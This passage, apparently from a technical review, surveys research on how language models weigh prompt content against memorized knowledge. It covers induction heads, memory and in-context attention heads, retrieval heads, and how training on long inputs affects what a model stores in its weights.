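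The experiments on length can't settle this because they mainly measure whether the model found a fact. Liu used random four-digit codes, which no model could have memorized, and recorded the probability of the right code but didn't classify the wrong answers. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact and several decoys in text from a novel, and did check GPT-4o's wrong answers. All six were decoy values from the prompt. The model may simply have confused similar facts, which is different from repeating a worked example.

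A better test would use questions with three different answers: one in a relevant passage, one in a worked example, and one that the model gives when it has no documents. Researchers could then add either neutral or competing text of the same length and record the probability of each answer and the attention on the passage. If the inference is right, the copied or remembered answer should become more likely as attention on the passage falls, even among prompts of equal length.

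Showing that too little attention to the passage causes copied and remembered answers would also require raising that attention without changing the prompt. Gao and colleagues tried a crude version of this by sharpening attention across the whole model, but accuracy fell, probably because the model hadn't been trained with sharpened attention. A useful test would have to change only the heads that attend to the passage and check whether copied and remembered answers become rarer.

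## Experiments on the model parts that copy and the parts that recall

Researchers can change a single attention head while a model is running and see how the answer changes. Such experiments have identified parts that copy text from the prompt and parts that recall stored facts. Most of these experiments used prompts of a few sentences, so they are better evidence of how a model copies or recalls than of why it does so more often in long prompts.

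### Finding the part responsible for an answer

Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds something to the row of numbers that represents a token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can convert one component's contribution into scores separately and see which tokens it makes more likely. They can also convert the running total after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see at which layer an answer appears.

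A component's direct contribution doesn't show how later layers respond to it, so researchers also switch components off by replacing their output with zeros, or rescale them by multiplying their output by a number. Suppose a prompt falsely names London as the capital of Poland, and one attention head adds 3 points to the score of "Warsaw" and 1 point to the score of "London" (these figures are invented). The table shows the effect of switching off or rescaling this head if nothing else in the model changes.

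| Head's output multiplied by | Score of "Warsaw" | Score of "London" | Probability of "Warsaw" out of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 12 | 11 | 73% |
| 0 (switched off) | 9 | 10 | 27% |
| −1 (reversed) | 6 | 9 | 5% |

In a real model, later layers react to the change, and another head may do the same job and hide the effect. A large effect could also come from general damage to the model, so careful researchers make the same change to other components for comparison.

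### Induction heads

Two attention heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated phrase. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the later of the two an induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and the model meets A again, the induction head makes B more likely. For the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works like this:

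1. At the first "sat", a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token, so the row of numbers for "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with these records and finds a match at "sat".
3. It attends to "sat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next token.
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same process leads to "on", then to "the".

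Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, and raises that token's score. Because the sequence is random, the model can't use stored knowledge to predict the repeated tokens.

Induction heads also cause errors in ordinary prose. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models got worse at predicting "Potter" as induction heads formed during training, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

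In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Models with one layer, which can't combine two heads in this way, developed neither the heads nor this improvement. Switching off the induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers removed almost all of the ability. But the small models had at most six layers, and Olsson and colleagues did no such experiments on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together.

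Some induction heads also match text by meaning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head did this in a puzzle that numbered each line by category, such as 1 for a month and a fruit ("June grape") or 2 for a color and an animal. When the model had to give the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The same head copied random sequences word for word, so learning from a worked example and copying its answer may depend on some of the same heads.

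### How this could produce a copied worked example

In the word-list example, the same question appears just before "lamp, river, coin" and again at the end of the prompt. At the end of the second question, an induction head would attend to "lamp", the word that followed the first question, and raise its score. Once the model has written "lamp", the head would do the same for "river". "Lamp" also appears in the example's list, followed by a different word, but a head that compares several preceding tokens would favor the example's answer because more of the recent text matches. Each copied word makes the match longer and the next copy more likely.

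Induction heads alone don't explain why a longer list leads to more copying, since the repeated question is there however long the list is. The longer list would also have to weaken the signal for "walnut".

Hsieh and colleagues didn't examine Yi-34B's heads, so this is only a plausible account of its copying. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites related evidence from a 2023 study by Halawi and colleagues, which used misleading prompts and identified heads that promote wrong answers. A direct test would switch off the induction heads in a model that is copying a worked example. If the model then answered "walnut, ladder, copper", the heads had been overriding a correct count. If it answered "the, of, and", the model probably didn't have a correct count for the heads to override.

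### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers often describe feed-forward layers as a memory with many entries. Each entry has a key, which responds to some pattern in a token's row of numbers, and a value, which the layer adds to the row when the key responds. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write the layer's output as

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where each v is a value stored in the weights and each m measures how strongly its key responds. If the row represents something like "capital of Poland", a key that responds to this could add a value that raises the score of "Warsaw". A real fact probably involves many entries in several layers.

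Attention heads copy from the prompt, but they also take part in recall, along with the feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that carry a country's name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the capital. One of them can map some countries to their capitals without help from the feed-forward layers.

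### Steering an answer with one head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that control whether a model answers with the capital it memorized or a false one in the prompt. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, each of which stated the false capital in one sentence and then asked for the country's capital.

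Yu and colleagues looked most closely at Pythia-1.4b, a small research model with 384 attention heads. They took 100 prompts where the model had answered with the false capital given in the prompt and 100 where it had answered with the real one, then measured how much each head favored one city over the other. A head in layer 15 strongly favored the memorized capital, and one in layer 19 favored the city in the prompt. They call the first a memory head and the second an in-context head.

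The unmodified model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the memorized capital 43% of the time. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, the shares became 86% and 4%. Strengthening the in-context head raised the share of answers giving the prompt's city by only about 12 percentage points. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized capitals only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward layers store much of the relevant knowledge.

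Reversing the memory head also made the model repeat the prompt's wording more often. The number of replies that began "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440 replies, 92% gave the prompt's city, and about 97% of all the replies that gave the prompt's city began with the copied phrase. The change may therefore have worked largely by making the model copy a whole sentence that happened to contain the expected answer. In a task where copying is wrong, the same change could replace answering from memory with copying from the context.

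The memory head also seems to be specific to geography, rather than controlling in general whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt. The words its weights promote most strongly include many place names and nationalities. Yu and colleagues tested the same change on other facts, such as which company developed a computer chip. The model gave fewer memorized answers, but it also gave fewer answers from the prompt and more invalid ones.

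### Heads that favor memory in one prompt and context in another

A head's role can reverse even when the fact and the false answer stay the same. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the small model Gemma with false prompts about capitals that contained either a single false sentence or a fluent paragraph supporting the false claim. The table shows how switching off each of four influential heads changed the probability of each answer, in percentage points.

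| Head switched off | False sentence: prompt's answer | False sentence: memorized answer | False paragraph: prompt's answer | False paragraph: memorized answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

Switching off any of the four heads helped the prompt's answer when the prompt used the single sentence, but with the paragraph, switching off either of the last two helped the memorized answer instead. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although "memory head" would be a more natural name for a head if switching it off helps the prompt's answer.

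They propose that a head's effect depends on its input from earlier layers, which changes with the prompt and with any change to an earlier head. This would also explain why adding more individually helpful changes can reduce the benefit. They ranked heads by how much switching each one off helped the memorized answer, then switched off several together in prompts with a false paragraph. The probability of the memorized answer rose from 3% to 12% with one head off and 24% with three, but fell back to 14% with ten.

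Li and colleagues' method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), uses only attention heads that have the desired effect, or at least do no harm, in every kind of prompt. It runs the model once normally and saves these heads' outputs, then runs the model again and adds scaled copies of those outputs, so that changes to one head don't distort the signal taken from another. The researchers report that JuICE beat earlier methods in most cases and nearly always restored the memorized answer, even when the prompt included a paragraph supporting a different answer. They tested six models with about 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

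### What decides between memory and the prompt?

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city test on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, with up to 32 billion parameters, to find out which results hold more widely. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and also tested athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and countries' official languages. They didn't switch off or rescale any heads. They changed the text and wording around the false statement. They also compared models by size and training, and facts by how often the names occur in ordinary text.

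| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| size of the model | larger models answered from memory more often, though this varied a lot between families |
| frequency of the country's name | a clear increase in answers from memory in 17 of 31 models |
| further training of Qwen3 after its initial training | 12.7 points fewer answers from memory |
| further training of Ministral to follow instructions | 20.9 points more answers from memory |
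| further training of Ministral to reason | 5.0 points fewer answers from memory |

Some models gave the memorized capital much more often for countries with common names, while others showed no such effect. Pythia-12B gave it 10.9% of the time for the countries with the rarest names and 74.5% for those with the most common. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have learned even the rare capitals firmly. But the name frequencies came from a general word list, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

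The effect of training also varied with model size. On authors, further training lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of answering from memory by 59.8 points but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate by 7.2 points.

In one variation, Fouilhé and colleagues made the false statement true by adding "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities of the prompt's city and the correct one. The smallest Pythia model still favored the prompt's city in 97% of cases, about the same as without "not". In Pythia-12B, the largest, the share fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model apparently favored a city because it was in the prompt, while the "not" also affected the largest. When 128 tokens of unrelated text came before the question, Pythia-12B favored the prompt's city in 26% of cases. This is a small sign that extra text can weaken the effect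 of a statement's meaning on a model's answer more than it weakens the model's tendency to repeat the statement's words.

The logit lens showed that, in every model family, the models did not clearly favor one city until the second half of their layers. This shows where the preference becomes visible, but not which components cause it. Pythia-2.8B relied less on a false statement when it was right next to the question. Fouilhé and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a simple induction-head account, but a plain induction head has no built-in preference for recent text.

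### Copying heads that lose the document

Sun, Zang and colleagues studied why a model given accurate documents sometimes writes longer answers containing claims that the documents contradict or don't support. They analyzed Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of question-answering, summarizing and writing tasks in which people had marked such errors. Their explanation is that copying heads, which pass information from earlier tokens into the current one, fail to get the document's content into the answer, while late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge.

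For every attention head, the researchers took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention and compared their internal representation with that of the token the model was writing. A high similarity suggests that the document's content is reaching the answer. For every feed-forward layer, they applied the logit lens just before and after the layer to see how much it changed the predicted next token.

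In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the document score was higher for truthful answers than for answers with errors. The heads with the strongest link to errors tended to be copying heads. Late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in answers with errors.

To test for a causal effect, Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise. Separately, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made the truthful answers much less likely than the same changes to nearby components did. This shows that truthful answers depend on these parts, but not that the parts cause errors in normal use, when no layer's output is multiplied by ten.

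In answers with errors, GPT-4o judged the passage that received the most attention to be relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases. So most of these failures seem to occur after the model has found the right text. Sun, Zang and colleagues suggest that other heads, which suppress copying, may then remove the information.

The evidence on stored knowledge is weaker. The feed-forward score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not whether it adds a remembered fact. The score was also lower in truthful answers that the model could have given from memory than in answers with errors. Large changes may therefore often come from guessing when the model hasn't stored the fact.

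The document score also detected errors better than the feed-forward score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one version of the detector scored 0.723 on RAGTruth with the document score alone and 0.695 with the feed-forward score alone. Using both raised the result only slightly, to 0.733.

Jeripity Venkata cites the same account to explain why irrelevant text can stop a model from giving an answer stored in its parameters. This seems backwards, because the account describes stored knowledge overriding the text. The account fits parametric fallback better.

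### Which experiments used long prompts?

The table compares the prompt lengths in these experiments. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, is the only one of these papers that tested changes to model components on long prompts.

| Experiment | Change to the model | Length of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | switched off heads in small models | up to 8,192 tokens, with the main measure comparing tokens 50 and 500 |
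| Yu and colleagues | rescaled one head | a sentence and a question |
| Li and colleagues | switched off or rescaled components | up to a paragraph of about 120 tokens |
| Sun, Zang and colleagues | disrupted heads, amplified feed-forward layers | within Llama 2's limit of about 4,000 tokens |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | none | up to 1,024 tokens of added text |
| Wu and colleagues | switched off retrieval heads | long hidden-sentence tests, with a model built for 80,000 tokens |

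Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy a hidden sentence from a long text into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that a head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies while the model writes its answer. If the head copies 9 of the sentence's 12 tokens, its score is 75%.

Wu and colleagues switched off the heads with the highest scores in a version of Llama 2 7B. The model then did much worse at finding the hidden sentence and made up answers instead. Switching off other heads chosen at random had no such effect. This is good evidence that a model needs particular heads to use a fact in a long prompt. But it doesn't show that a long prompt makes those heads fail, and a made-up answer is parametric fallback only if the model would also give it without the text.

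The score also counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Those heads may be the ones that fail when a question phrases a fact differently from the document, as in the Wikipedia questions that Yi-34B answered poorly.

Wu and colleagues found that the version of Llama 2 trained further on long text used the same retrieval heads as the original. This supports applying findings from short prompts to long ones. A model probably doesn't use entirely different mechanisms when the prompt gets long, so induction heads and stored facts should still be available.

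However, if replacing one sentence with a paragraph can reverse a head's effect, adding 100,000 tokens could too. Liu observes that research has treated knowledge conflicts and prompt length as separate problems. The experiments on short prompts therefore identify possible causes of the failures, but can't show which of them become more common as prompts grow.

A model that answers from memory may have missed the relevant passage, or it may have found the passage and then lost its content, as in most of the errors that Sun, Zang and colleagues examined. Fu and colleagues' question about Wang Nan could help to distinguish these failures. Researchers could save the output of the retrieval heads when the prompt contains only the biography of the speed skater Wang Nan, then insert it into a run with 100,000 irrelevant tokens. If the answer changed from "table tennis player" to "speed skater",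 the long prompt had stopped those heads from delivering the fact. If the answer stayed the same, the problem probably lay in later layers.

Sun, Zang and colleagues reduced errors by checking each token for signs of a mistake and, when they found them, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the late feed-forward layers. On RAGTruth with Llama 2, they multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the layers' output by 0.2. This can help when the heads have attended to the right passage. If they have attended to a distractor, strengthening them would push the model further toward the wrong text.

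## Training on long inputs and its effect on stored knowledge

Training on long inputs may teach a model to use its prompt but leave less knowledge in its weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi at Johns Hopkins University propose this in *Information Abundance Paradox*, published in August 2026. If the context already contains the information a prediction needs, the model can predict correctly by using it, so training puts less pressure on the weights to store it.

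Suppose a novel mentions a character's home town on page 1 and again on page 50. A model that reads one page at a time can reliably predict the town's name on page 50 only if its weights store that name. If the model reads all 50 pages at once, it can copy the name from page 1.

Uzunoglu and colleagues use the term "context addiction" for a model that does well with useful context but badly when the context is missing or misleading. They first compared released models with shorter and longer context windows. Microsoft's Phi-3 comes in versions with windows of 4K and 128K tokens, and the Allen Institute for AI released versions of OLMo 3 from before and after a training stage that extended its window from 8K to 65K. On knowledge and reasoning tests with short prompts, the long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

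The long-window versions had trained on more text, so too little training can't explain the gap. But the extra text was also different, and training on new material can make a model lose earlier skills. The comparison therefore can't show that the longer window caused the gap.

### Pretraining with different windows

To isolate the effect of context window length, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the window from 512 to 32,768 tokens and kept the other training settings the same. They trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, in four passes over the same 2.5 billion tokens from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. The researchers used only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window showed the model more of the same book.

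Scores on language understanding and closed-book multiple-choice questions peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens, while prediction of ordinary text peaked at about 8,192. Performance declined beyond those lengths at all four model sizes, and two other ways of representing token positions gave the same pattern.

The long-window models did worse even though they used more computation. Training the 259-million-parameter model took about 28 GPU-hours with a 512-token window and 83 with a 32,768-token window.

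The lengths of the test questions suggest another explanation, though. The best training window was roughly 15 to 32 times the average length of the test items:

| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (text prediction) | 28 | 512 |
| closed-book multiple choice | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (text prediction) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 135 | 2,048 |
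| WikiSPAN (text prediction) | 504 | 8,192 |

About 5% of the tokens in a 2,048-token window have fewer than 100 tokens before them, compared with 0.3% in a 32,768-token window. The long-window models therefore trained on relatively few predictions from short contexts, which most of the tests required. They might have done worse for that reason even if they had stored just as much knowledge. Researchers could check this by putting thousands of tokens of unrelated text before each closed-book question. If the long-window models then caught up, their unfamiliarity with short contexts would be the better explanation.

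The decline on SuperGLUE also suggests a broader loss than forgotten facts, since its tasks mainly test language understanding. The closed-book tests included medical exam questions, and old novels are a poor source of answers to those.

Short windows also worked better in larger models trained on web text. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Average scores on nine standard benchmarks generally fell as the window grew, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to books or very small models.

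But it also raises a problem for the hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues filled each window with randomly chosen web documents, most of them much shorter than 8,000 tokens. A longer window therefore mostly added unrelated text, which couldn't have supplied the facts the model needed. The decline persisted when they stopped the model from attending across documents in the same window, so at least part of it probably has a cause other than abundant relevant information. In *Oblivionis*, Shi, Ma and colleagues suggest one: a longer context contains more information but is harder to learn to use with limited data and model capacity.

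Zhu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by starting training with a window of a few dozen tokens and gradually widening it to 32,000. This raised the average score on standard benchmarks to 54.3%, from 50.7% with the full window throughout, and the average on long inputs to 13.5%, from 9.7%. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the loss from long windows by changing when in training they use them.

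Uzunoglu and colleagues measured all their scores at the end of training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models often switch back and forth during training between following examples in the prompt and following memorized patterns, so a score taken only at the end of one run can be misleading. Uzunoglu and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging three to five runs per setting.

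### Fine-tuning with relevant and irrelevant sentences

The fine-tuning study tests the hypothesis more directly because it holds the amount of text roughly constant and varies its relevance. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight single-sentence "documents" written by a Gemini model, usually totaling about 150 to 225 tokens.

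During training, none, four or all eight of these sentences were relevant, and the rest came from another subject. For example, one question was which condition is most likely to cause symptoms similar to anxiety, and the answer was an overactive thyroid. A relevant sentence explained that this condition produces too much thyroid hormone, while an irrelevant one described how companies follow a dominant firm's prices.

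The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting sentences, misleading sentences or none. The table gives average accuracy across the four subjects. In each cell, the first number is for training with no relevant sentences and the second for training with eight.

| Model | Supporting sentences in the test | No sentences | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.7 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
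| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.1 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant sentences raised scores when the test sentences were sound and lowered them when the test sentences were misleading or absent. The drop without test sentences was statistically significant for every model except the 8B one. When the test included sentences, training with four relevant sentences had most of the effect of training with eight. For example, when the test sentences were misleading, the 14B model scored 30.2% after training with four and 28.5% after training with eight.

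Part of the difference comes from the models trained without relevant sentences, which apparently learned to ignore the text. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model scored 36.9% when given misleading sentences. Training with irrelevant sentences raised its score to 43.0%, while training with relevant ones lowered it to 28.5%. The relevant sentences always supported the right answer during training, so the models could not learn when to doubt them.

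The lower scores without sentences don't necessarily mean that the models stored less knowledge. The test questions were new, so most of the knowledge they required must have come from the original training. Fine-tuning probably changed how readily the models used this knowledge. The study added only about 200 tokens of text, so it shows the effect of relevance in training but not the effect of long inputs.

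### A theorem about what the weights must store

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a longer context can never increase the minimum amount of information that the weights have to hold. They measure this information as

I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

where τ is the task to be learned, W is the trained weights and H is uncertainty, which one can measure in bits. The difference is how much knowing the weights reduces the uncertainty about the task.

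For example, suppose a cipher adds the same secret number, from 0 to 9, to every digit, and wraps around to 0 after 9. If all ten numbers are equally likely, identifying the secret one takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information. If the prompt contains only the digits to encode, a model that makes no errors must store all 3.3 bits in its weights. If the prompt also shows that 25 becomes 47, the model can work out that the number is 2, so its weights don't need to store any of those bits.

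For a context of k tokens, the researchers define the minimum as

I_k(ρ) = the lowest possible I(W; τ) for which the average error is at most ρ

The theorem is that if m is a longer context than k and contains the same k tokens, then

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any model that reads k tokens and keeps its average error at or below ρ.
2. Build a model that reads m tokens, discards all but the original k and then does exactly what the first model does. It has the same weights and makes the same errors.
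3. Every solution for the short context therefore has an equivalent for the long one. The long context may allow other solutions too, and adding options can't raise the minimum.

The theorem shows that a model can store only the minimum, but training won't necessarily find that solution. In the cipher example, a model could store the secret number even though the prompt reveals it. Adding useless text also doesn't change the minimum a model must store. The theorem compares models at a fixed error limit, whereas training normally keeps reducing the error, so a model might use the longer context and still store just as much.

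### When extra examples lead to dependence

Whether a model comes to depend on its prompt seems to vary with the task. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models (0.3 to 7.5 million parameters) on four artificial tasks: operations on strings of 0s and 1s, rearrangements of letters, digit-by-digit arithmetic and the cipher described above. Each prompt contained solved examples followed by a new problem, and the number of examples varied between models.

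In the tests, the examples followed either the right rule or a consistent wrong one. For instance, when the right rule was to swap 0s and 1s, the wrong examples left the digits unchanged. A large gap between the scores with right and wrong examples means that the model followed the examples even when they were wrong.

For the tasks with 0s and 1s and with letters, the gap grew steadily with the number of training examples in each prompt, and it grew more in larger models. It stayed the same for arithmetic and changed for the cipher only with the largest number of examples. Adding useful text to the prompt therefore doesn't always make a model depend on it more.

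The researchers think models become dependent on the examples when using them is simpler than learning the rule. Their rough measure of complexity was the average size of the gradient, the correction that training calculates for the weights at each step. With more examples, the gradient shrank in the two tasks where dependence grew, but not reliably in the other two. However, gradients also shrink when a model makes fewer errors, so the result may show only that the examples made those two tasks easier to learn.

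### Feed-forward layers and attention

If a model learns to use its context instead of storing facts, training should change attention more and the feed-forward layers less. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the gradients in the two. Fine-tuning with eight relevant sentences gave a lower ratio of feed-forward to attention gradients than fine-tuning with no text, in all 20 combinations of model and subject. In the pretraining study, the ratio fell by 0.04 to 0.05 with each doubling of the window.

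A smaller gradient may not mean a smaller change to the weights, though. The pretraining study used AdamW, a standard training method that rescales each weight's correction according to the size of its recent gradients. The shift is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't measure how much knowledge went into either part.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models, again with eight relevant sentences, but let training change only the attention weights or only the feed-forward layers. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the attention-only models scored.

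| Model | Supporting sentences | No sentences | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.5 | −1.9 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +9.0 | −1.9 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.2 | −2.9 | −12.0 |

Changing only attention made the models follow the sentences more, whether or not they were sound. This is causal evidence that how much a model relies on its prompt depends on which part of the model training changes. The evidence about answering from memory is weaker, since the difference when the sentences were absent was significant only for the 4B model. The experiment also doesn't show that the shift in gradients was large enough to cause the dependence seen in ordinary fine-tuning.

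Models fine-tuned with relevant sentences also attended to the supplied text more during the test. In Qwen3-1.7B, the increase occurred in layers 4 to 16 for all four subjects. Like the experiments on individual heads, these results link attention to the use of the prompt.

### Other studies of training and context

Earlier work by Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, supports the fine-tuning result. Models trained on examples with supporting text made better use of such text, but stored and used less parametric knowledge.

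Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, found that training on long inputs can make a model rely more on its prompt without weakening its stored knowledge. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on either UltraChat, a set of short conversations, or ChatQA2, which contains long inputs. The model trained on long inputs scored slightly higher on the general knowledge test MMLU, at 62.8% against 61.5%. Replacing the UltraChat model's feed-forward layers with those from the ChatQA2 model raised its accuracy on questions about capital cities from 90.6% to 92.9%.

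The two versions differed much more when the prompt contained a false statement. Zheng and colleagues told the models that Shijiazhuang was a new city in the USA and then asked whether it was in China. The version trained on short conversations answered 99.8% of such questions correctly, while the one trained on long inputs answered 50% correctly. The researchers interpret the lower score as a sign that the model trusted the prompt too much. But if every question worked like the example, a model that always believed the prompt would score close to zero, so 50% would indicate confusion or partial trust. The training sets differed in content as well as length.

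Whether training makes a model rely more on the prompt also depends on what the model already knows. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked models during ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In tests where the prompt contradicted the model's memory, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that came from the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%.

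The proposed explanation compares two kinds of training example. One passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and another says that Einstein did, and each comes with a question about which instrument the person played. The model needs the passage to answer about Emmy but can answer about Einstein from memory. Early in training, questions like Emmy's cause larger errors, so the corrections push the model toward using the passage. Once it gets those right, most of the remaining corrections come from questions like Einstein's, and they reinforce answering from memory. So training on relevant passages makes the model rely on them most when it doesn't already know what they say.

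In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models rejected a brief false statement more often than the corresponding base models did. But when the prompt contained a coherent false passage, both kinds of model followed it in 88% to 100% of cases.

*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models learned a task faster during fine-tuning when the prompt contained supporting information. This rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which useful context always reduces what a model stores in its weights.

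### Effects on fallback and copying

Training that makes a model use its context more should reduce parametric fallback when the model finds the right passage. When it misses the passage, its answer from memory may be worse. The fine-tuning results give a rough idea of this trade-off if missing the passage has the same effect as not having it. Suppose Qwen3-14B finds the passage for a share f of the questions. Its expected accuracy is then

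- 86.3 × f + 64.7 × (1 − f) after training with irrelevant sentences
- 89.8 × f + 58.4 × (1 − f) after training with relevant ones

Training with relevant sentences breaks even on overall accuracy when f, the share of cases in which the model finds the passage, is about 64%. If the model finds the passage less often, as it might in a very long prompt, this training lowers its overall accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B gained much more from the sentences, so its break-even point is only about 17%.

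The calculation assumes that the passage is right. If it is wrong, a model that relies more on its prompt is more likely to repeat the error. An agent like the one that played *Pokémon* might then be less likely to start an unfounded search for the Tea, but more likely to continue it once the Tea was in its notes.

The effect on copying from a worked example is harder to predict. Uzunoglu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and didn't measure copied phrases. A model that relies more on its context might make better use of the word list, or it might follow the worked example more closely. Training with the GEAR reward is more selective, since it favors quoting evidence over quoting distractors.

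Developers could also make the training text less reliable, so that following it isn't always right. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained models on controlled data to find out when they learn to use both stored knowledge and the prompt well. The models learned this only when documents repeated information and moderately contradicted themselves, and when some facts were much more common than others. The contradictions may work like those planted in a test, by penalizing a model that always follows its prompt. Mixing long and short training data can also help. Zheng and colleagues found that equal parts gave the best score on school math problems, though training only on long data was best for MMLU.

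Some researchers build models to store fewer facts in their weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look up names, dates and other facts in a database while writing. The training loss excluded errors in predicting the retrieved facts, so the models were not directly trained to memorize them. On a biography-writing test, the method raised the factual precision of a model with 382 million parameters from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger.

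*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more flexible way to search the database. Its 360-million-parameter model scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Such models are designed to rely on supplied text, which works well as long as the database is available and correct. If an entry is wrong, the model will probably copy the error.
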